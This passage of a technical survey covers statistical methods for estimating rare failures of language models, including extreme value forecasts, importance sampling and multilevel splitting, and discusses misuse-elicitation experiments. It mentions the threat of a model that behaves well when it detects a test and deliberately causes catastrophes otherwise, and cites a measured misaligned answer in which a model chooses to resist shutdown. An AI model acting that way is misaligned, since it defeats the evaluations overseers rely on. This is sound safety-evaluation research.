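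A thousand passed tests all record the same result, so there is no tail to extrapolate from. Extrapolation needs a continuous score, such as a severity rating for each answer. For language models, the score can also be the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to a fixed query shows the behaviour of interest. A query can pass a test and still have an elicitation probability well above zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful queries to the open model Llama-3.1-8B in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When the model gave only its most probable answer, 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful one. After 10,000 random samples per query, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer.

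### Two theorems about extremes

*Extreme value theory* is the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Let Mₙ be the highest of n i.i.d. scores. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns what happens to Mₙ after shifting and rescaling, much as the central limit theorem does for averages. If the rescaled maximum approaches any limiting distribution (other than a single fixed value), then up to location and scale the limit is

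$$G(x) = \exp\left(-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right),$$

which becomes exp(−e^(−x)) when ξ is 0. The number ξ determines the shape of the tail. When ξ is positive (the Fréchet shape), the tail is heavy and falls off like a Pareto distribution with tail index 1/ξ. When ξ is zero (the Gumbel shape), the tail thins out roughly exponentially, as for normal, log-normal and exponential distributions. When ξ is negative (the Weibull shape), the scores have a finite upper limit.

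Pass-or-fail results don't meet the theorem's condition. If a failure is scored as 1, the maximum is 1 as soon as one test fails, and no rescaling turns that into a spread of values. A coarse score has the same problem. The automated judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful queries gives only five grades, from 0 to 1, so the highest of many grades is 1.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem describes all the scores above a high threshold u, instead of only the maximum. Under the same condition, the amount by which a score S exceeds u approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

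$$P(S-u > y \mid S > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ is 0. Here ξ is the same as before and σ sets the scale. This leads to the *peaks-over-threshold* method. The evaluator chooses u, fits ξ and σ to the excesses, and multiplies the fitted probability by the share of tests above u.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 test scores exceed u, and a score of u + 10σ would be a catastrophe. If ξ is 0, a catastrophe happens about once in 440,000 uses. If ξ is 0.2 and σ is the same, it happens about once in 4,900. If ξ is −0.1, it can't happen. With 100 excesses and a true ξ near zero, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about 0.1, so the data could easily fit any of the three values.

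The method requires scores that come from one distribution and are independent or only weakly dependent. It also requires a tail regular enough to have a limiting shape, and a threshold inside that tail. The theorems don't specify where the tail begins, so the evaluator has to choose the threshold. If it is too low, ordinary scores determine the fit, and if it is too high, few scores are left to fit.

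*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily these choices produce false findings. Zhou scored the toxicity of answers from four open models and tested whether ξ revealed differences that the average and the size of the tail did not. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

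Even the larger sample gave misleading estimates at first. They put ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails. A ξ of 1 or more implies an infinite average, but the scores were probabilities, which can't exceed 1. The classifier had given many toxic answers nearly identical scores just below its maximum. After Zhou transformed the scores to an unbounded scale, ξ was between −0.18 and 0 for all four models. One pair of models still appeared to differ, but only with the threshold at the 97th percentile, not at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes at least 31,400 prompts per model when 5% of the scores exceed the threshold.

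### When extremes come in clusters

Extreme value theory can tolerate some dependence between scores. If a sequence is stationary and distant scores are nearly independent, the usual correction is the *extremal index* θ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$P(M_n \le x) \approx F(x)^{\theta n},$$

where F(x) is the probability that a single score is at most x. The average cluster of extreme scores has about 1/θ members. In the Klotz model with a repeat probability of 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, so θ is 0.1.

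As with pass-or-fail tests, clustering makes a sample with no failures more likely. Suppose one request in 100,000 exceeds a given level. The chance that none of 100,000 requests exceeds it is 37% if the requests are independent and 90% if θ is 0.1.

An evaluator who fits a tail distribution to scores from consecutive steps of an agent's run should keep only the highest score from each cluster, since ten scores from one cluster contain little more information than one. Drawing test queries at random from stored traffic removes the clusters, so the sample gives a fair estimate of how common dangerous queries are but no information about how they will cluster in use. Keeping one score per cluster is not a valid correction if the dependence never fades, as when a hidden flaw affects every request or none.

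### Forecasting a model's worst query

Jones and colleagues applied this theory to language models. Their method starts with m evaluation queries and the elicitation probability p of each. It converts each probability into an *elicitation score*,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so it avoids the hard ceiling that probabilities have at 1. The method then takes the ten highest scores and estimates, for each, the share of queries that would score higher. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of that share:

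$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the worst of n queries, the method looks for the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds. Its share is 1/n, so

$$-\log n = aQ(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Jones and colleagues' own equation has a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the fitted line and appears to be a misprint. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the version with a plus. Converting the score back into a probability gives

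$$-\log p = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Because a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 10⁻³. Then −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a drop of a quarter. The line extends that drop to every further factor of ten:

| Number of queries | −log p | Forecast for the worst query |
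|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 1.23 | 29% |

In this example, a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. The misprinted equation would put the worst of 100,000 queries at 99% instead of 2%.

The forecast is sensitive to a few queries. In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the top 0.1% is a single query. Halving that query's probability would make the forecast for 100,000 queries 0.6%, and doubling it would make the forecast 6%. Fitting ten scores instead of two points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

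Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three kinds of risk. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, about 2% for 100,000 queries in the example. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. For a threshold of 10%, the line gives about one query in 7 million. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

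$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

In the example, the top 1% of queries alone would create an aggregate risk of about 40% over 100,000 queries, although the worst of them probably causes a failure only about one time in 50. A developer who looked only for queries that reliably break the model would miss most of this risk.

### Is the line really straight?

The straight line is an extra assumption. Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel shape by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, where loss falls predictably as computing power grows. They don't prove that elicitation scores have this shape, and even a Gumbel shape doesn't guarantee a straight line over several orders of magnitude. Normally distributed scores belong to the Gumbel class, but the logarithm of their survival function bends downwards. A straight line through the thresholds for their top 1% and top 0.1% puts the one-in-a-billion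 score at 7.7 standard deviations above the mean, when the true value is 6.0. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the forecast is instead too low.

The line also implies that p approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. If a model's worst query causes a failure only 5% of the time, extrapolating far enough will therefore overestimate the risk.

### How well did the forecasts work?

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues studied misuse. For each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. In most of these tests, a failure meant producing one fixed sentence of harmful information, or a keyword within it, because the probability of that output can be computed without sampling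 any answers. The evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments for worst-query risk had 10,000 to 90,000.

A second set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts, each giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a role such as medical or sales assistant. A failure was a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as choosing to resist a shutdown.

The baseline was a *log-normal* forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores instead of concentrating on the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

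| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For misuse, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so if both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. The typical error fell from about 2 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to about 1.3 with 1,000.

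The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. An unbiased forecast of the level that one query in n exceeds would be too low 63% of the time, not half the time as Jones and colleagues say, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds that level. The forecasts therefore clearly err on the side of caution. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to how the method assigns a rarity to each of the top scores, which makes the fitted line extrapolate too high on average.

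The fixed sentence is a narrow proxy, because a model can phrase the same dangerous information in many other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers per query and checking for the keyword anywhere in each answer. The worst-query forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of the cases where no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some deployment query did, the forecast predicted that a deployment query would exceed that threshold.

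These results come from favourable conditions. The same generator produced the test and deployment queries, so their distributions were identical. The extrapolation also covered at most three orders of magnitude, because Jones and colleagues needed the true answers for comparison. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but no experiment has tested it over that range.

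### Forecasts for unseen queries

Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from new queries, without assuming a shape for the tail. They took 309 harmful questions and had the model Grok-3 reword each one 25 times. They then estimated each wording's elicitation probability by importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model being tested and reweights them. Rewording a question could change the probability greatly. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the chance of a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%.

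They then split the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the forecast chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The forecasts matched the deployment set well at several thresholds. But the formula uses the observed distribution directly, and Angell and colleagues say they don't rely on the limits from extreme value theory. The formula therefore can't forecast anything worse than the worst evaluation query. With about 2,300 evaluation queries and 5,400 new ones, it gives a 90% chance of exceeding a threshold just below the highest observed probability, and a 0% chance of exceeding that highest probability.

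The random split also made the task easier. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a given question end up in the deployment set is about one in 7,500, so the evaluation set almost certainly included some version of every question. The experiment therefore supports forecasts only for new wordings of familiar questions. Testing forecasts for new questions would require putting all the rewordings of a question on the same side of the split.

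### How a forecast can fail without warning

In the earlier example, the model was forecast to fail 2% of the time on the worst of 100,000 queries. Suppose it also fails 90% of the time on queries containing an unusual phrase, which appears in one query in 100,000. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the ten highest scores, the fitted line and any measure of its fit are the same as they would be without this flaw. But the phrase has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 deployment queries, in which case the model fails 90% of the time on the worst query.

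The forecast fails because the scores of ordinary queries contain no information about the phrase. Distribution shift isn't the cause, since the test and deployment distributions are identical here. The evaluator can still use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.3% of queries contain such a phrase. Extrapolation can improve on that bound only for failures that are more extreme versions of the near misses in the sample.

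Schwarzer and Niekum make this point mathematically. They divide the error of Jones and colleagues' forecast into sampling noise, an effect of curvature in the tail, and a term for rare kinds of query that the evaluation set lacks. This last term always biases the forecast downward. They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, using the probability that an answer begins with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the forecast was too low for each of the eleven open models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend as models grew.

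Forty-four prompts is a very small evaluation. In a separate analysis of a similar score, with 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was slightly too high instead. Jones and colleagues' queries also came from a single generator, so they were probably more alike than real users' prompts. That would make it less of a problem if the evaluation missed a kind of query.

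Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and the most effective attacks were usually missing from the evaluation set. Fine-tuning the model to reduce the forecast's error cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold, while training only to lower the risk cut it less than sixfold. A gentler version of the fine-tuning cut it about threefold on the toxic prompts. But the training sets included the rare attacks, so the method doesn't help with a kind of failure that nobody has sampled. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

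An earlier use of extreme value theory in machine learning failed in a similar way. CLEVER, a score that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published in 2018, estimates how much an attacker would have to alter an image to fool a classifier. It measures how steeply the classifier's output changes at random points near the image, then uses the largest slopes to estimate the steepest slope anywhere nearby. If that slope is gentle, small alterations can't change the classifier's answer.

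*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample. It adds a step to an easily fooled network that rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels. The images look almost the same, but the network's output is now flat everywhere except at sudden jumps. Random points almost never land on a jump, so every measured slope is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, even though it is about as easy to fool as before. Engineers call this *gradient masking*, because it hides the slopes that an attack or a test would use.

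CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, but Goodfellow showed that replacing the jumps with very steep, narrow ramps satisfies the theory and still hides the slopes from a finite sample. Rounding inside a computer can have the same effect by accident. Testers who know about the rounding step can remove it first, but otherwise they will see a good score and no warning. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the method avoids one common source of vanishing slopes by reading the network's output before the final squashing step, and that sampling many points probably gets it out of small masked regions. The paper accepted that layers without usable slopes, such as a rounding step, remained a concern and needed separate treatment.

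An evaluator can catch some of these problems by forecasting the highest scores in one part of the test set from another part. If the two parts contain different kinds of query, this also tests whether the forecast carries over from one kind to another. The check can't reveal a kind of query that is absent from both parts. A deliberate search for failures might find one, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also turn up failures too rare to matter, or miss real ones by covering the wrong queries. They suggest continuing to track the highest elicitation probability after release and refitting the line as queries arrive. For the unusual phrase in the example, the first sign would probably be a single query far above the line that a user had already sent.

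## How can failures too rare for ordinary sampling be estimated?

An evaluator can sample from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then correct the estimate for the difference between the two distributions. This can reduce the number of samples needed from a billion to a thousand, but if the method fails, the estimate can be far too low and still look precise.

Plain sampling struggles because it produces so few failures. If an evaluator runs n independent tests and reports the share that fail, the relative error (the standard error divided by p) is

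$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

In n tests with failure probability p, the expected number of failures is np. Estimating p with a relative error of 3% requires about 1,000 expected failures, which means about a billion tests when p is one in a million.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a *proposal distribution* Q, which the evaluator chooses so that failures come up often. Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

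$$p = \sum_x P(x)f(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from Q, so the evaluator samples from Q, weights each failure by w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and divides the sum of the weights by the number of samples. If Q makes a failing input 1,000 times more common than it is under P, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The evaluator can calculate this ratio because both distributions are known, unlike in the likelihood-ratio bound for distribution shift, where the same kind of ratio was unknown.

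Suppose p is one in a million, and the proposal makes every failing input 500,000 times more common, so half of its samples fail. Each failure then has a weight of two in a million. Out of 1,000 samples, about 500 fail and their weights add up to about 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about one in a million, with a relative error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need a billion tests to match that error.

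In practice, a proposal makes some failures more common than others, so the weights vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right).$$

Here r is the share of proposal samples that fail, and χ² is the variance of the weights among failures divided by the square of their average. If r is one half and χ² is 9, the evaluator needs 19 times as many samples as with equal weights. A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in the original distribution. Every weight would then equal p, and a single sample would give the exact answer, but building that proposal requires already knowing p.

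### A precise estimate that is ten times too low

Suppose the same system fails in two ways, one accounting for 90% of the failure probability and the other for 10%. Half the samples drawn from the proposal are failures, but all of them are of the less common kind. After 1,000 samples, the estimate is one in 10 million, a tenth of the true value, with an apparent relative error of 3%. All the weights are equal, so the effective sample size looks ideal, and repeating the whole procedure gives nearly the same answer.

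The formula is correct only if Q can produce every failing input that P can. Evaluators often ensure this by drawing a share λ of the samples from the original distribution P (*defensive sampling*), which also keeps every weight at or below 1/λ. The estimate is then correct on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. If λ is 10%, about 100 of the 1,000 samples come from P, and the chance that any of them fails in the way Q misses is about one in 11,000. If one does, its weight is about 10 and the estimate jumps to 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Otherwise the estimate remains ten times too low.

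Yang and colleagues warn that checks based on the observed weights share this weakness. The very large weights that would expose the problem belong to samples that the proposal almost never draws. An evaluator therefore needs some other reason to think the proposal covers all the important ways of failing.

### Three sources of chance

Whether a deployed model fails can depend on the request, the sampled answer, and the environment, such as whether a website is down when an agent tries to read it. p is one in a million if one request in a million always causes a failure, but also if every request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. In the first case the evaluator has to search through requests, while in the second they can take any request and search through possible answers. Most of the estimators below handle only one of these three sources of randomness.

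### Failures that cluster on particular inputs

Kim and colleagues searched for inputs that cause failures, using mathematics templates from GSM-Symbolic with about 100,000 versions of each question. A model failed a question if most of its 4 to 24 sampled answers were incorrect.

The failures clustered heavily around particular input values. On one template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from versions in which the recipe's ratio used 1 cup of water. The model tended to convert cups into teaspoons in these versions, although the question didn't ask for it. On another template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, and on a third, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's involved an area of 35. Majority voting made the clustering stronger because it removes errors that occur on only some attempts and leaves those that an input causes almost every time.

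The *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein published in 1999, uses such clusters to build a proposal. It starts by sampling all values equally often. After each round, it takes the failures, weights them by P/Q as in importance sampling, and calculates a new probability for each value j of each number or name in the question:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(j)=\frac{\text{total weight of failures with value } j}{\text{total weight of all failures}}.$$

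If the number 1 accounts for 86% of the weighted failures, its new probability is 86%. Among proposals that choose each value separately, this update gives the one closest to the perfect proposal by a standard measure. Kim and colleagues moved only a tenth of the way towards the new probabilities in each of ten rounds, so that a few early failures would not have too much influence. They then mixed in some plain samples and used the mixture for importance sampling.

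The method's largest saving was for Gemini on one template with 16 votes per question, where it needed 156 times fewer model runs than plain sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. With four votes on the same template, it saved almost no runs. Over all the published settings with 10% plain samples, the median reduction in runs was about 3-fold and the second-largest was 17-fold. The estimated failure rates were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, well above the 0.001% that "five nines" allows. The estimates were still precise enough to separate models that perform similarly on ordinary benchmarks. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen 0.061%.

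The method updates its proposal using only the failures it has already sampled, so a round without any leaves the proposal unchanged. If p were one in a million, ten rounds of 100,000 samples (the largest size in the study) would have a 37% chance of producing no failures. The gain also disappears when failures don't cluster, because then no proposal of this kind is much better than uniform sampling.

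### Reaching a rare failure in steps

*Multilevel splitting* can start without any failures if the evaluator has a graded score, such as the severity of an answer. It sets a series of increasingly severe levels F₁ to Fₘ, where reaching Fₘ is the failure of interest, and writes the failure probability as

$$p = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

A probability of one in a million can be estimated as the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The evaluator runs 1,000 random inputs and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest of those 100 scores becomes the first level. The evaluator then makes small random changes to the 100 inputs to produce 900 more. The rules for accepting a change ensure that the new inputs follow the original distribution restricted to scores above the level. The evaluator again keeps the top 100, and repeats these steps until the scores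 reach the level that counts as failure.

Six steps take 5,500 runs. If the samples at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need 18.5 million runs to match it. The real error is larger because the altered inputs resemble the ones they came from. Splitting has to reach actual failures, whereas an extreme-value forecast extends a line beyond the data. But splitting relies on the score rising as inputs get closer to failure. In the previous section's example of a phrase that makes a model fail without warning, inputs close to the phrase have ordinary scores, so splitting would probably discard them at the first level.

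Splitting comes from particle physics, and structural engineers have long used a version called subset simulation. In driving simulators, the score can be how close a car comes to a collision. Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in 2019, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) recount in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

Text is harder to change slightly than images are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called RARETRAP, which converts 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), using the vocabulary of a small second model. Small changes to the numbers then give related prompts. The method needs only the tested model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. Eshra and colleagues used it to measure how often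 models run on for thousands of tokens or repeat themselves endlessly.

On the same set of prompts, the chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The rarest behaviour estimated was an answer of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort, with a rate of about 2.3 in 10,000 prompts. That estimate took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would produce fewer than one such answer on average. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so the result applies to the model and its filter together. Eshra and colleagues found that RARETRAP agreed with plain sampling in the four settings where they compared the two, but they don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer behaviour.

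### Rare answers to a fixed query

When the query is fixed, chance comes from the model's sampling of its answer. Because the model chooses one token at a time, the weight of a whole answer y is a product over its L tokens:

$$w(y)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{P(y_\ell \mid y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1})}{Q(y_\ell \mid y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1})}.$$

Small differences therefore build up. If the proposal gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% lower than the original model does, the answer's weight is about 28,500.

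Angell and colleagues use a proposal distribution based on an altered copy of the tested model that fails more often. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's and switch back to the original model partway through the answer, after which each token's probability ratio is exactly 1. They use a version of the cross-entropy method to choose how much to blend and when to switch.

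That choice requires some observed failures. Yang and colleagues' method, *Iterative Unalignment*, instead adjusts the proposal using a substitute signal that is available before any failure occurs, and a penalty limits how far the proposal moves from the original model. They tested it mainly on harmless events, such as whether a particular token appears in a generated text, because they could find the true probabilities accurately. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every text, including the many that never contain it.

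*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered model. Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 answers with the original model, each with a weight of one in 1,000, and pauses after a few tokens. If ten of them look likely to end in failure, the method can make ten copies of each and give each copy a tenth of that answer's weight. It also removes some of the other answers and gives their weight to similar ones that remain. The copies then continue separately. Bad guesses about which answers are likely to fail make the estimate noisier, but it is still correct on average.

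The three studies differ greatly in the models and events they cover:

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Rarest events checked | Reduction in samples or computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | About 1 to 14 billion | About one in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times |
| Yang and colleagues | About 120 million and 2.6 billion | About one in a billion | Over 800 times on average, for token events rarer than one in 10 million |
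| Liu and colleagues | 33 million | About one in 80,000 | Up to 2.2 times |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion | One in 400 | Not reported for this model |

Angell and colleagues could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query, but at that probability these contain only one failure on average, so the two agree only loosely. When Liu and colleagues compared methods on the 33-million-parameter model, Angell and colleagues' method did worse than plain sampling. The spread of its estimates over 40 runs implies that it needed about 1.6 times as many samples for the same precision. A large gain in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

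The weighted ensemble results are also mixed. On the small model, the best version's average over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference value, but a single run of 14,336 samples had a typical error of about 160%. A version that scored unfinished answers only by how harmful they already looked needed over twice as many samples as plain sampling. On Llama-3.1-8B, weighted ensemble estimates varied across five runs about as much as, or more than, plain sampling's for the two more common kinds of harmful answer. They varied clearly less only for the rarest kind, and five runs are too few to measure that gain well.

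The method does have an advantage if the evaluator later broadens the definition of failure, because a proposal built for the old definition may almost never produce the newly included answers. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, which made failures about six times more common. When they reused the original samples, the two proposal-based methods gave estimates around 60% too low, while the weighted ensemble versions were within about 14%.

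Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence at very low probabilities, and their figure of 800 accounts for training the proposal distribution. After they trained it for GPT-2 Small, estimates from 128 samples were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability for events rarer than one in 10 million. But a token's own probability is an unusually good signal for guiding the search. For an event such as an agent gaining permissions and deleting important data, they suggest using a necessary step as the signal, such as issuing a delete command. If the signal favours only some routes to the event, the estimate can be too low even when the importance weights look normal.

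### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Importance sampling and splitting give a useful estimate only if they find failures. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the risk even when nobody can find a failing input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) shows why this is possible in principle, using the example of SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one chosen string is practically impossible, but the output behaves as if it were random, so the probability of that string is easy to estimate at one in 2²⁵⁶.

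Because a neural network is less uniform than a hash function, the Alignment Research Center hopes to use the network's internal structure to estimate rare failures. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a hypothetical engineering assistant and a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability that all are active is 10⁻⁴⁰, which can be calculated even though no search would ever find an example. If they always occur together, the probability is 1%. The Center's approach therefore depends on knowing which parts of a network vary independently, and its proposed methods track how the distribution of internal values changes from layer to layer.

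One reason to estimate such rare failures is that a model might behave well whenever its input looks like a test. It might mistake a test for real use so rarely that testers never see it fail. The Center expects a model that sometimes causes catastrophes deliberately to do so far more often than a safe model would by accident, so even a rough estimate of the failure probability could distinguish the two. In 2024, however, the Center reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

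Wu and Hilton compared methods for estimating how often a given rare token would be a language model's top choice. They used models with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions in which each token is independent of the others. For each distribution, they picked 256 output tokens with reference probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they found by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimator could use only 65,536 runs.

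Two of the four estimators used importance sampling. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that gave the target token a high score. The other two estimators used *activations*, the numbers a network computes before producing its output. One split the activations from each input into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumed that the uncorrelated parts were independent, which they may not be. The other, the simplest of the four, fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

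Both importance sampling methods did better than recombination, and the normal curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, while the random walk worked better on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. The reference values were imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 50%.

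Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation methods because these methods could lead to new ways of making models safer. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate mostly means finding failing inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training it to lower an estimate based on activations could also reduce failures that nobody has found.

### Why the best estimator depends on the cost of an underestimate

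To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton needed a penalty for errors. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, their penalty is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

An estimate that is ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and importance sampling gives zero whenever it finds no failures. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, before scoring the methods. Parulekar and Liu object that an evaluator with a new model won't have those probabilities. They propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator set how much more heavily to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

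They also add an estimator that applies multilevel splitting to activations. Its score is how far the target token is ahead of or behind the model's best alternative. Activations are continuous, so the method can change them slightly without searching through text. On Wu and Hilton's models and distributions, with about equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With much larger penalties for underestimates, recombination did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

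An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer the method that errs on the high side, while one choosing which failures to investigate first might prefer the method with less bias, since every false alarm takes time. But a method that tended to overestimate on three small models may still underestimate on another. Splitting also samples activations from a simplified distribution fitted to real ones. If the fit is poor in the tail, the estimate is wrong even if the sampling works perfectly, and Parulekar and Liu traced some large underestimates to this cause.

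### Progress on networks with random weights

The Alignment Research Center has since outperformed plain sampling on simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained networks with random weights. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs, rather than running any inputs through the network, and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's *cumulants*: the means, the covariances, and further numbers that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one.

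Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network of fixed depth and under some technical conditions, the calculation can reach the same error as sampling with less computation, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks of width 256, the most efficient versions beat plain sampling about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10-fold to 100-fold with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

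The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using a computing budget equal to 5,695 plain samples. For probabilities near two in a million, their relative error was below 30%, compared with about 1,000% for that many plain samples. The method outperformed all the alternatives they tried for probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

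Nobody has yet extended these results to a trained language model. Training gives the weights structure that the calculation doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues think an estimator may need the training history to identify that structure. The calculation also requires a formula for the distribution of inputs, which nobody can write for users' requests.

### Choosing the distribution

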